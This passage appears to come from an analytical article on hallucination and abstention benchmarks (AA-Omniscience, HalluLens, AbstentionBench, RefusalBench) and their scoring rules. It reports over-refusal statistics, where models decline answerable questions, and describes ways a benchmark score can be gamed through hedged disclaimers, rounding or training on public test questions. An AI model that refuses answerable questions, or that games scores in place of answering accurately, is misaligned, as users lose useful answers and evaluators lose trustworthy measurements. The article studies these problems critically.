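| Gemini 3 Pro | 71 → 61 | 28 → 9 | 1 → 30 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 49 → 42 | 44 → 14 | 7 → 44 | 4.3 | 0.9 |
| Grok 4 | 49 → 36 | 47 → 15 | 4 → 49 | 2.5 | 1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37 → 34 | 30 → 20 | 33 → 46 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

The mitigation removed 30 of GPT-5's errors and 7 of its correct answers, or about four errors for each correct answer. The ratios are approximate because the published scores have only two decimals, and Claude's could be anywhere between 2.5 and 5.

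Every model did far better than it would have by withholding answers at random, so the mitigation does separate right answers from wrong ones. Gemini's ratio is the lowest mainly because it made fewer errors before the mitigation. Relative to chance, it did as well as GPT-5, since both ratios were nearly five times what random withholding would have produced.

The drop in coverage is still large. GPT-5 went from answering 93% of the questions to 56%, and a quarter of the remaining answers were wrong. About a third of the errors made by Gemini, GPT-5 and Grok remained, because a model that makes the same mistake twice passes the check. Two-thirds of Claude's errors remained. Claude had already abstained on a third of the questions, probably including many where its two answers would have differed.

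The counts also give the penalty, L, above which the mitigation raises a model's score. The mitigation gains L points for each error it removes and loses 1 point for each correct answer it removes, so GPT-5's score rises when 30L is more than 7, or L is above 0.23. The break-even penalty is about 0.3 for Claude, 0.4 for Grok and 0.5 for Gemini. A penalty of little more than half a point would therefore favour the mitigation for all four models, even if none of them were told about the penalty.

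Scoring the same answers at higher penalties gives the following results, which rounding could shift by up to 0.1.

| Model | Unstated, L = 3 | Unstated, L = 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.1 → 0.3 | −1.8 → −0.2 |
| GPT-5 | −0.8 → 0.0 | −3.5 → −0.8 |
| Grok 4 | −0.9 → −0.1 | −3.7 → −1.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.5 → −0.3 | −2.3 → −1.5 |

When the prompt stated a penalty of 3 or 9, all four models' baseline scores were also negative, and the mitigation again raised every score. The counts behind these scores can't be recovered in the same way, because each penalty came with a different prompt and so produced different answers.

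### What stating the rule changes

When the rule is unstated, the mitigation can only withhold answers, so it lowers accuracy whenever one of them was right.

At a stated L = 0, abstaining is pointless, so when the two answers disagreed, Kalai and colleagues had the system ask the model to pick the better one instead of abstaining. This step accounts for the accuracy gain of 1 or 2 points, and it would probably raise accuracy without a stated rule too. The result illustrates only that a system that knows the rule can switch between abstaining and guessing, and so do well whether or not wrong answers are penalized. It is not evidence that abstaining helps under accuracy scoring.

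Even without any mitigation, stating the rule also changes what the models do. At L = 1, it raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok's from 0.02 to 0.22, but Gemini's by only 0.03. For Grok, stating the rule helped about as much as the mitigation (0.21), which needs a second answer and a consistency check for every question.

Telling Claude never to abstain raised its accuracy from 37% to 46%. It had been abstaining on 33 questions in every 100, and if it then answered nearly all of them, it got about 9 right, or roughly 27%. Its abstentions on those 9 had been false refusals, but abstaining on all 33 was still better at L = 1, where 9 right and 24 wrong answers would have lost it a net 15 points.

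### o4-mini and GPT-5-thinking-mini

OpenAI illustrates the incentive to guess by comparing two of its models, the older o4-mini and the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini. The *Nature* paper repeats the comparison, calling the newer model GPT-5-mini, and adds runs in which both models were instructed to make their best guess. The table gives percentages of all SimpleQA questions.

| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | No answer |
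|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2025 | o4-mini | 24 | 75 | 1 |
| | GPT-5-thinking-mini | 22 | 26 | 52 |
| *Nature*, no stated rule | o4-mini | 20.6 | 76.8 | 2.6 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 16.0 | 20.8 | 63.2 |
| *Nature*, told to guess | o4-mini | 20.2 | 79.3 | 0.4 |
| | GPT-5-mini | 21.8 | 76.7 | 1.5 |

In the 2025 figures, o4-mini is 2 percentage points more accurate than the newer GPT-5-thinking-mini but makes almost three times as many errors. Deducting more than about 0.04 points per wrong answer would put GPT-5-thinking-mini ahead. The newer model makes fewer errors only partly because it answers fewer questions. If o4-mini's answers were withheld at random until it also answered 48% of the questions, it would get 36% of all questions wrong and 12% right, compared with 26% and 22% for GPT-5-thinking-mini.

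The runs with an instruction to guess are more informative because they compare a model with itself. GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose by 5.8 points and overtook o4-mini's, but its errors rose by 55.9 points, nearly ten extra wrong answers for each extra correct one. Only about 9% of the extra answers were correct, compared with 43% of those it gave without the instruction, so few of its abstentions had been false refusals.

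Developers evidently care about more than accuracy, which complicates the argument about incentives. OpenAI released GPT-5-thinking-mini even though it scored lower on accuracy than its predecessor, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, which answered only about a third of the questions in SimpleQA Verified. Kalai and colleagues also did not train any model on open-rubric scores, so their claim that new scoring would reduce hallucination is still a prediction.

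### Questions that come without a penalty

People who use chatbots rarely say how much a mistake would hurt them, and Kalai and colleagues accept that closed rubrics are more realistic in this respect. A model could follow every stated penalty and still guess too often when the prompt doesn't mention one. The developer therefore has to choose a default. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* estimated this default for Google's Gemma 27B, which tended to abstain once its confidence fell below 38.6%. By the formula above, it behaved as though it would lose about 0.6 points for a wrong answer.

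A benchmark could instead test whether a model works out the stakes from context. It would penalise errors about elevator limits more than errors about acronyms, without telling the model. But people would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

The scoring also has only three categories. Like SimpleQA's usual grading, it gives no credit for hedging a wrong answer. It treats small and dangerous errors alike, and a biography with one false date counts the same as one with ten. Kalai and colleagues deliberately kept the scheme simple and suggest that later evaluations score hedged answers.

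### Whether models follow a stated threshold

Stating a threshold helps only if the model applies it. The four models abstained more as the threshold rose, in all cases but one, according to Kalai and colleagues. But at penalties of 3 and 9 a program that always output "I don't know" would have beaten all of them without the mitigation. The score can be rewritten as:

score = coverage × (1 − (1 + L) × risk)

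The score is negative exactly when risk is above 1/(1 + L). So when the prompt told the models to answer only if they were at least 90% likely to be right, more than 10% of each model's answers were wrong. With a threshold of 75%, more than 25% were wrong.

Kalai and colleagues attribute this to overconfidence. Alternatively, a model may have a usable estimate of its chance of being right but not compare it with the threshold. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested this on twelve versions of four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average share of 500 factual questions on which the twelve versions abstained.

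| Prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wording of Kalai and colleagues | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With an added line allowing only an answer or "I abstain" | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The added line raised abstention by about 70 percentage points at every threshold. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% did not increase abstention, and under the original wording it reduced abstention by about 5 points. More abstention under a stated rule can therefore be a response to the wording. Other wordings of the 75% rule produced abstention rates from 10% to 35%. A line that gave no threshold and told the model to say "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer produced 55%.

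*Penalty-Framed No-Valid-Option MCQA* (2026) removed the correct option from multiple-choice questions and varied the penalty for a wrong answer. The stated scoring gave 4 points for a correct answer and deducted 0.5, 1 or 2 for a wrong one, which puts the confidence threshold for answering at 11%, 20% or 33%. According to Moon, an instruction to abstain affected the models more than the size of the penalty did.

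Moon also checked whether individual decisions were consistent. If a model declines a question at a threshold of 50%, it shouldn't answer the same question at 90%, unless the prompt has changed its confidence in the answer. On average, 13.5% of a model's questions broke this pattern at some pair of thresholds, and for one model 40% did.

In a further test, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it. With a stated probability of 70%, the model should give the answer at a threshold of 50% and withhold it at 90%. The models averaged 0.037 on a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following the rule exactly. Since the prompt supplied the probability, overconfidence alone can't easily explain the low average, although some models gave considerable weight to their own view of the answer.

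Small models may be worse at responding to the threshold. In three model families, the larger version responded to it more in that test, and Qwen3-14B reached 0.46. But on ordinary questions, with the added line in the prompt, raising the threshold increased Qwen's abstention by only 3.4 points.

Studies that include larger models find partial compliance at best. In *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026), as the penalty rose, the models' stated confidence hardly changed and remained as useful for ranking answers, but by Moon's account abstention hardly changed either. At penalties of 10 or more, the models scored lower than they would have by acting on their stated confidence. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) told 11 leading models of penalties as high as 100 points, which implies answering only when at least 99% confident, but the penalties changed abstention only partly.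 In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, GPT-4o instead abstained too often. Moon notes that it abstained on 47% of questions when the threshold was only 10%.

Instead of relying on the model to follow the threshold, an operator can apply it outside the model. Moon had each model guess every answer, recalibrated its P(True) score on graded answers, and released only the guesses that scored above the threshold. Coverage then fell as it should, from 46% at a threshold of 50% to 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. At 50%, this method scored higher than the prompt with the added line for all twelve models, but at 75% there was no clear difference. The method depends on suitable calibration data. When Moon calibrated the scores on TriviaQA and applied them to PopQA, which includes many obscure facts, the system did worse at 75% than if it had abstained on every question.

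Training a model to follow thresholds also had mixed results. Moon trained OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter model, on examples with thresholds of 50% and 90%. It then answered 31% of questions at a threshold of 50% but only 17% at a threshold of 30%, where it should have answered more. A version trained on four thresholds did answer fewer questions as the threshold rose. But both versions mostly stopped abstaining when the prompt also asked for a reply of a few words, and the share of questions they answered at a threshold of 75% rose to about 93%.

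## AA-Omniscience and the ways a leaderboard score can be raised

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark of hard factual questions, already deducts a point for every wrong answer. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and ranks AI models, released it in November 2025. Its prompt states that admitting ignorance is better than giving a wrong answer, but not how much better, so it discloses only part of the scoring rule. The company publishes several scores from the same answers, and a developer can raise each in a different way, sometimes without making the model more useful.

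### How the benchmark works

An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions in AA-Omniscience, whereas people wrote those in SimpleQA (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025). The agent takes facts from authoritative sources, such as official software documentation, and turns them into questions with one short answer. It then revises or discards questions that are ambiguous, too easy, too similar to others or too dependent on one source. For example, it narrowed a question about a case on remoteness of damage in contract law by adding that the Privy Council decided the case in 2020. It discarded a question about the date of the last change to the Python 3.13 documentation. The researchers also tested the questions on models from many leading developers to make sure the set was hard enough.

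The first version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics in six domains: business, law, health, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. The researchers chose these domains partly because they account for 44% of US wages and partly because work in them depends on getting facts exactly right.

Models answer without search tools or documents, and a language model grades each response as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and the reference answer is 24.8. An answer of "25" is partially correct, "28.0" is incorrect, and a response stating that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

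By October 2026 the best models were answering many of the questions correctly, so Artificial Analysis released version 1.1, with 3,000 questions. It removed questions that had become too easy to distinguish between models, along with the 600 it had published with the first version. It also corrected faulty questions and added new ones. Most models score lower on version 1.1 because of these changes alone, and scores from the two versions are not comparable.

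### What each score rewards

Suppose a model gets c questions right, p partially right and i wrong, and abstains on a, out of N in total. The company reports three scores:

accuracy = c/N

net score = 100 × (c − i)/N

hallucination rate = i/(p + i + a)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by all responses that are not correct. It differs from risk, which divides wrong answers by answers given, and from the overall error rate, which divides them by all questions.

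SimpleQA has a different combined score, the F-score. It is the harmonic mean of two shares: correct answers out of all questions, and correct answers out of those attempted. It simplifies to:

F = 2c/(2c + 2i + a)

The table applies the three combined measures to the earlier example of a model that answers 100 questions, 70 of them correctly.

| | Right | Wrong | No answer | Net score | Hallucination rate | F-score |
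|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing withheld | 70 | 30 | 0 | 40 | 100% | 0.70 |
| Detector withholds 40 | 54 | 6 | 40 | 48 | 13% | 0.675 |
| Random choice withholds 40 | 42 | 18 | 40 | 24 | 31% | 0.525 |
| Everything withheld | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The detector raises the net score from 40 to 48 but lowers the F-score from 0.70 to 0.675. The net score deducts 1 point for each wrong answer, so an answer is worth giving only if it is more than 50% likely to be right. The 40 answers the detector withholds are below that threshold on average, since only 16 of them (40%) are right.

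The F-score has a lower threshold, which depends on the model's current score. Answering one more question, with a chance x of being right, adds 2x to the numerator on average. It adds 1 to the denominator either way, because an answer counts 2 there and an abstention counts 1. F therefore rises on average if x is more than half the current F. In the example this threshold is about 34%, so the withheld answers were worth giving. The F-score gives the least knowledgeable models the most reason to guess, since a model with an F of 0.2 gains from any guess with more than a 10% chance of being right.

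The hallucination rate is lowest for a model that never answers, and it falls when a system withholds correct answers. If the system with the detector also withheld 20 of its 54 right answers, it would still give 6 wrong ones, but the rate would drop from 13% to 9%. The rate can also rise when a model learns more. If the model instead learned the answers to 30 of the 40 questions on which the system abstains, and the system gave them, it would give 84 right answers and 6 wrong ones. The rate would rise to 38%, even though users would be much better off.

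### Why the company chose these scores

Jackson and colleagues intend the hallucination rate to isolate what a model does when it doesn't know the answer. Its advantage over the alternatives is that it doesn't depend on how many easy questions the test contains. Removing 20 questions that the model answers correctly would lower the net score in the table's top row from 40 to 25 but leave the hallucination rate unchanged.

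Artificial Analysis' launch announcement, *AA-Omniscience* (2025), argues for the net score much as Kalai and colleagues do. It holds that a model should never make up facts, though it accepts that a failed attempt can be useful in programming. Making the penalty equal to the reward keeps the score easy to read, since zero means as many wrong answers as right ones.

Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score zero by refusing every question, which would have placed it fourth of the 36 models in their first test. No model did this, they note, and even the one that answered least often attempted 42% of the questions. They also suggest that a future version could deduct only half a point for a wrong answer. That would move more models above zero and lower the rank of a model that refuses every question, but a model could then raise its expected score by guessing whenever its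 confidence exceeded 33%, rather than 50%.

Withholding answers at random multiplies the net score by the share of answers that remain, so refusing every question gives a score of zero. Random withholding therefore raises the score of any model that gives more wrong answers than right ones, and lowers a score that is already positive. Only three of the 36 models scored above zero.

### Two upgrades with very different gains

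This difference lets us check how much of a published improvement a developer could have got by withholding answers at random. Liquid AI makes small models that run on phones and laptops. Its LFM2.5-8B-A1B had a stage of reinforcement learning meant to teach it to abstain on questions beyond its knowledge, according to *Liquid AI Releases LFM2.5-8B-A1B* (2026). Interfaze's *LFM2.5 8B A1B* lists the scores of this model and its predecessor. The table compares them with two Google models that appeared on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* leaderboard in March 2026. All four results come from the first version of the benchmark, and the figures for wrong answers are derived from the published scores. The last column shows the older model's results if its answers were withheld at random until it answered as many questions as the newer one.

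| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partially right | Net score | Older model, answers withheld at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM2-8B-A1B | 7% | 86% | 7% | −78 | |
| LFM2.5-8B-A1B | 9% | 33% | 58% | −25 | −35 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56% | 40% | 4% | 16 | |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55% | 22% | 23% | 33 | 13 |

Liquid AI's model gained 54 points, and random withholding would have earned 43 of them. The new model doesn't abstain at random, since it gives almost 9 right answers per 100 questions and random withholding would have left only about 3. But 79% of its answers are still wrong, compared with 92% before. That improvement is much smaller than the gain in net score or the fall in the hallucination rate from 93% to 37%.

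Gemini 3.1 Pro is a stronger case. Its predecessor scored 16 and would have dropped to 13 if it had withheld answers at random, but the new model scored 33. It gave 18 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions and only about one fewer right answer. Random withholding can't explain that gain, though better abstention may not account for all of it, because the newer model may also know different facts.

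### The December 2026 leaderboard

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 leads the current board, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. At its highest reasoning setting it has an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. The difference is the share of wrong answers, about 12%. The remaining 9% are abstentions and partially correct answers, so the hallucination rate is 12/21, or about 57%, though rounding in the published scores means it could be from 51% to 63%. When Fable doesn't get a question right, it usually gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining, but it gives wrong answers to only about one in eight of all questions.

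A different set of models has the lowest hallucination rates. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium reasoning setting, and Gemini 4 Argon, at its high setting, both have a rate of 4%. Liquid AI's LFM3-1.7B, which has only 1.7 billion parameters, is third at 8%. Another tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, at one point had the lowest rate on the first version of the test, when Artificial Analysis put it at 1%.

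LFM3's low hallucination rate is not the result of knowing a lot. Liquid AI's *Introducing LFM3* (2026) compares the model with five other small models on the public questions. The F-scores below are calculated from those results, with partially correct answers counted as abstentions.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Net score | Hallucination rate | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFM3-1.7B | 7.1% | 6.6% | 0.5 | 7% | 0.12 |
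| MiniCPM5 2B | 9.1% | 14.1% | −5.0 | 16% | 0.15 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.8% | 25.2% | −15.3 | 28% | 0.15 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 13.2% | 41.2% | −28.0 | 47% | 0.17 |
| LFM2.5-2.6B | 8.8% | 41.9% | −33.2 | 46% | 0.12 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 15.7% | 72.8% | −57.2 | 86% | 0.17 |

LFM3 has the lowest accuracy of the six but the highest net score. It gives a right or wrong answer to only about 14 questions in 100, and almost half of those answers are wrong. A program that always output "I don't know" would come second, half a point behind. Qwen3.5 4B answers more than twice as many questions correctly as LFM3 but comes last. On the F-score, the two Qwen models lead and LFM3 drops to fifth.

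The high ranking still matters for some uses. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model with little knowledge but a low hallucination rate may suit systems that can search, because it can leave the questions it can't answer to the search. Liquid AI sells LFM3 for this kind of use. Without a search tool, LFM3 is of little use on facts as hard as these.

### When Carbon is the better choice

Whether Fable or Carbon is better depends on how serious an error is. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, reports that Carbon's rate is the lowest among models that answer at least 45% of questions correctly, so its accuracy is at least 45%. Three settings of Fable hold the top places with net scores of 67, 65 and 64, so Carbon's accuracy can't be much above 66%, or its net score would be higher than 64. Within these limits, a hallucination rate of 4.2% means that Carbon gives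 wrong answers to between 1.4% and 2.3% of all questions.

With a penalty of L for each error, Fable scores 79 − 12L. Carbon scores 45 − 2.3L at the lower limit and 66 − 1.4L at the upper limit. Carbon overtakes Fable when L is about 3.5 at the lower limit and about 1.2 at the upper limit. So Fable is better if the penalty for a wrong answer is no larger than the credit for a right one, and Carbon is better if the penalty is four times the credit. At a penalty of 9, which corresponds to answering only above 90% confidence, Fable would score about −29 and Carbon between about 24 and 53.

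This calculation assumes that neither model changes its answers. Telling Fable about the higher penalty might make it abstain more often, though the models that Kalai and colleagues tested only partly complied with stated penalties. An outside detector could also withhold Fable's most doubtful answers. Fable gives many more correct answers than Carbon, so with a good detector it might still score higher even if some of those answers were withheld.

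### A composite that can punish a correct answer

Many readers will see these results only as part of the company's Intelligence Index, a ranking that combines nine tests. The Index doesn't use the net score. Instead it adds accuracy, with a weight of 10%, to 1 minus the hallucination rate, with a weight of 5%. In points out of 100:

contribution = 10 × accuracy + 5 × (1 − hallucination rate)

A model that never answers gets the full 5 points for its hallucination rate. A model that always answers, and is never partially correct, gets none of those points, so it needs an accuracy above 50% to score higher than the model that never answers.

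The formula can also lower a strong model's score when it learns a correct answer. Out of 100 questions, Fable gets about 79 right and 12 wrong, for a contribution of 10.04 points. Suppose it learned the answer to one question on which it now abstains. Its accuracy would add 0.10 points, but its hallucination rate would rise from 12/21 to 12/20 and subtract 0.14, so its contribution would fall to 10.00. The loss is tiny, but it isn't an artifact of rounding in the published scores. Correcting a wrong answer instead would raise the contribution to 10.25.

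The two ways of combining the results can also put different models first. Fable leads Carbon on net score, but Carbon leads on the Index formula if its accuracy is above about 53%, which is well within the possible range.

### Vague answers and grading errors

A model can also avoid penalties by answering vaguely. In one example from the grader's instructions, a model is asked who first proposed a philosophical thought experiment. It says it doesn't know, but that it could have been either of two people, one of whom is correct. This counts as not attempted. A developer could therefore train a model to put a disclaimer before every doubtful guess, which would remove the penalty while still giving the user the guess. The model would get no credit for right guesses, so this would raise the net score only for guesses that are more likely wrong than right. It may not be cheating under Yona and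 colleagues' definition, which doesn't count suitably hedged errors as hallucinations. Rounding is less defensible. A model that is unsure of a decimal can give a whole number, which may be graded "partially correct". That grade carries no penalty and lowers the model's hallucination rate.

The instructions are somewhat inconsistent about numbers. They require an answer to be correct to the last significant figure of the reference, yet they count a height of 1.75 metres as correct when the reference is 1.73. They also count 100.2 million as correct when the reference is 100 million, but 28.1 million as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. The grade for a borderline answer may therefore depend on which example the grader follows.

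Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash as grader because it agreed with human grading more closely than three other models did. Version 1.1 uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna instead. Changing the grader doesn't necessarily change scores much. When Artificial Analysis moved several of its checks to a newer model in August 2026, most models' Intelligence Index scores changed by less than a point, though one rose by 2.7 (Artificial Analysis, 2026). But those figures are for the whole Index and could hide larger changes on a single test.

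Errors in grading or in the reference answers distort the hallucination rate most for the best models, because the rate is calculated only over responses that aren't correct, and these models have few of them. Suppose 3% of the reference answers are wrong, similar to the share of faulty questions that Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA. A model that knew everything and answered every question would be marked right on 97% of them and wrong on 3%. Its net score would be 94, but its hallucination rate would be 100%. If 3 of the 12 answers per 100 questions that Fable is marked wrong on were actually right, its hallucination rate would be 50% instead of 57%.

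GPT-5 wrote the questions for the first version, which could also favour OpenAI's models if questions phrased its way are easier for them. Jackson and colleagues raise this possibility and suggest using several models to write future questions.

### Public and private questions

A developer could raise every score at once by training a model on the questions. To limit this, Artificial Analysis published only 600 of the original 6,000 questions for developers to use in their own tests and kept the rest private. If a model had memorised the public questions, it should do better on them than on the private ones.

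At the launch of version 1.1, the company compared 86 models' net scores on the public and private questions. The correlation was 0.991, and public scores were on average 0.2 points lower. This is good evidence that the public questions are representative of the whole set, but weaker evidence that nobody has trained on the test. The company had removed the questions it published in 2025, so developers had had little chance to train on the new public ones. The comparison is more useful as a baseline for models released later.

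A high correlation between public and private scores can also hide contamination in a single model, because the models' scores vary so widely that one suspicious result among 86 would barely change the correlation. If one model scored 15 points higher on the public questions, the average difference between public and private scores would change by less than 0.2 points. Anyone looking for contamination should therefore compare each model's two scores. This would still miss a developer who had obtained the private questions and trained on both sets, because both scores would rise.

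### One number in a headline

Reports often give only one of the three scores, and the hallucination rate is the easiest to misread. Voss's article describes Carbon as hallucinating 4.2% of the time, which makes it look worse than it is, because Carbon answered at most 2.3% of questions wrongly. The same mistake would be much larger for Fable, which answered 12% of questions wrongly but has a hallucination rate of 57%. *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks* defines the rate as the share of all answers that are wrong, but gives one model an accuracy of 54% and a hallucination rate of 88%. These can't both be shares of all answers, because they add up to 142%.

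The reasoning setting also affects a model's hallucination rate. The headline of *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (Martindale, 2026) calls Carbon the model least likely to hallucinate. Less than a week earlier, *Google unveils Gemini 4 Carbon, retaking the world's no. 1 spot* (Franzen, 2026) had reported that Carbon hallucinated more than its predecessor, Argon. Both can be right, because the launch results in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) are for Carbon at its high reasoning setting, while Carbon at medium has the lowest hallucination rate on the current board.

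A model with a hallucination rate of 4% could have almost any accuracy, since it might know nearly everything or hardly ever answer. Readers can calculate the shares of right and wrong answers from any two of accuracy, net score and hallucination rate. For example, an accuracy of 50% and a hallucination rate of 4% mean that the model answers 2% of all questions wrongly. The remaining 48% are abstentions and partially correct answers, which these scores can't separate, so calculating the exact coverage also requires the number of partially correct answers.

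## HalluLens and other tests that count refusals of answerable questions

AA-Omniscience scores a refusal the same whether or not the model could have answered the question. Distinguishing the two cases requires a test that includes both questions the model should answer and questions it should decline.

In *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, Hintsanen (2026) ran one test in which every item called for abstention. The test put 100 general-knowledge questions to three OpenAI models without a supporting document and counted every answer as a hallucination, even a true one. GPT-4o scored 0% with an ordinary prompt and 100% when the prompt told it to abstain if the evidence was insufficient. A program that always output "ABSTAIN" would also have scored 100%. Hintsanen's other test included ten questions that a supplied text did answer, and the instruction made GPT-4o decline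 one of them. Ten questions are too few to estimate a rate, but the larger test couldn't have detected refusals of answerable questions because it treated abstention as correct on every item.

A test made up only of answerable questions has the opposite fault, because every abstention then looks like a failure.

### Three meanings of "answerable"

Researchers use three methods to decide which questions are answerable. They can look at the question itself, which has no answer if it rests on a false assumption or asks about something nobody knows. They can check whether a supplied document contains the answer. Or they can check whether the model being tested answered the question correctly before the intervention.

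Only the last method identifies false refusals in the strict sense, where the same model could have answered. It also takes the most work, because the researcher has to run the original model on every question, preferably several times, and repeat this for each new model. Labels based on the question or the document can be reused across models, but they count some questions as answerable that a given model has no chance of getting right.

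Whatever method researchers use, they get the clearest results from matched pairs, such as the same question with and without a crucial fact, because the topic then doesn't reveal which version is answerable.

### HalluLens

HalluLens has three new tasks, and Bang and colleagues generate fresh questions for each evaluation so that developers can't train on them. The first task, PreciseWikiQA, has 5,000 short questions based on Wikipedia pages drawn equally from ten levels of prominence. A language model writes each question from one section of a page and then answers it from the same section. The researchers checked a sample of these reference answers and found that 97.2% were correct.

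Another language model judges whether each response is a refusal and, if not, whether the answer is correct. The benchmark reports the false refusal rate separately from the risk, which is the share of attempted answers that are wrong.

The second task, LongWiki, has 250 prompts that call for at least a paragraph. It measures precision, the share of claims that Wikipedia supports, and recall, the number of supported claims divided by 32. It combines the two into an F1 score, which makes it harder to score well with a few safe claims. A response with five claims, all supported, has a precision of 100% but a recall of 16%, so its F1 is 0.27. A response with 40 claims, 30 of them supported, gets 0.83.

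The third task consists of questions about things that don't exist. Bang and colleagues made 8,000 names of animals, plants, bacteria and medicines by recombining parts of real names, then checked them against databases. They also had language models invent 1,950 businesses, events and products, and used a search engine to confirm that none existed. A model fails if it responds as if the thing were real.

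The table gives results for seven of the 13 models. The last column averages the two sets of invented names.

| Model | Refused Wikipedia questions | Wrong when it answered | Right, as a share of all questions | Did not accept invented things |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83% | 48% | 9% | 87% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 52% | 37% | 30% | 76% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 57% | 27% | 32% | 93% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20% | 50% | 40% | 59% |
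| Claude 3 Haiku | 64% | 51% | 18% | 60% |
| GPT-4o | 4% | 45% | 53% | 58% |
| Mistral 7B | 8% | 81% | 17% | 14% |

Llama 3.1 405B had the lowest risk of all 13 models on PreciseWikiQA, with 26.84% of its answers wrong, but it refused 56.77% of the questions. GPT-4o gave more right answers per 100 questions (53, against Llama's 32) but also more wrong ones (43, against 12). If a right answer earns one point and a refusal earns none, Llama scores higher when the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about 0.66 points.

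The 56.77% is an upper limit on the share of questions Llama refused despite knowing the answer. Bang and colleagues treat a question as answerable if Wikipedia contains the answer, but a model doesn't retain everything it trains on. Comparing two Llama models of the same size gives a rough idea of the difference. Llama 3.3 70B answered 32 more questions per 100 than Llama 3.1 70B, and got about 10 more right and 22 more wrong. If the two know much the same facts, the older model knew the answers to fewer than a third of those extra questions.

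The last column is also hard to interpret without the first. Llama 3.1 8B refused real questions almost as often as it rejected invented things, and Claude 3 Haiku refused real questions slightly more often. GPT-4o accepted many more invented things than Llama 3.1 405B did, but the gap between its rejection and refusal rates was wider (54 points, against 36). These gaps are only a rough guide, because the Wikipedia questions ask for one precise fact, while the questions about invented things ask for a general description. A matched set would ask for the same description of real and invented plants. It would also show that the Gemma models declined to discuss invented medicines because they declined to discuss any medicine.

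These models all date from 2024. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested ten newer or similar open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, including Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 3, on answerable and unanswerable questions from three older datasets. Before a model wrote anything, they compared its most likely first token for an abstention with its most likely first token for any other response. On average, the models leaned towards answering 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% for Qwen 3.5 9B to 41% for Gemma 3 4B. A small classifier that used selected activations made the right choice 12.2 percentage points more often and cut false abstentions by a factor of 2.5. So these models could have abstained more accurately with information they already had. The results don't show how the largest models of 2026 would do on HalluLens.

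### AbstentionBench and the effect of reasoning training

Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *AbstentionBench*, combined 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions and tested 20 models. They distinguish six situations that call for abstention:

- nobody knows the answer
- the question assumes something false
- the answer may have changed since the model's training
- the answer depends on personal opinion
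- the background information lacks an essential detail
- the user's intention is unclear

For example, a question that asks how much prednisone to give a dog is missing a detail if it states the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight.

For mathematics and science, the researchers took problems that begin with background information and paired each with a copy containing only the final question. The unanswerable copy is guaranteed to lack information, but it is also shorter, so a detector trained on such pairs could learn to judge questions by their length.

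The main score is recall, the share of questions the model should abstain from on which it did abstain. Model size made almost no difference, with Llama 3.1 scoring 0.66 at 8 billion parameters and 0.68 at 405 billion. Recall varied far more by dataset, from nearly perfect on one set of unknowable questions to nearly zero on multiple-choice medical questions with no patient details.

Reasoning training lowered recall in both of the main comparisons, while accuracy on answerable questions rose.

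| Model | Accuracy | Abstention recall |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| Same model after reasoning training (DeepSeek R1 Distill) | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Same model after reasoning training (s1.1) | 0.80 | 0.43 |

Kirichenko and colleagues report an average drop of 24%, which by these figures means 24 percentage points. The models lost 30% and 39% of their original recall. They often expressed doubt in their reasoning but still gave a definite answer, sometimes after making up the missing information. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise found that reasoning models have internal signs that a problem is unsolvable but fail to abstain.

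Part of the drop may come from the researchers inserting the words "Final Answer" after s1.1's reasoning, which could prompt a definite reply. The effect also doesn't extend to every reasoning model. OpenAI's o1 had a recall of 0.66, close to that of most ordinary models, and the reinforcement learning stage of the Tülu 3 models lowered recall by only one or two points.

### RefusalBench and altered documents

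*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) starts with a question and a document that answers it, then alters them so that refusing is correct. It has 176 ways of doing this, in six categories: ambiguity, contradiction, missing information, false premises, the wrong level of detail, and requests for opinions or predictions that facts can't settle. For example, a contradictory company report might give revenue as both $10 million and $12 million.

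Each alteration has three strengths. The model should still answer at low strength but refuse at medium and high strength. Four language models produced the altered versions, and the researchers kept only those that all four approved. A human expert accepted 93.1% of a sample from the single-document set and 88.3% of one from the multi-document set.

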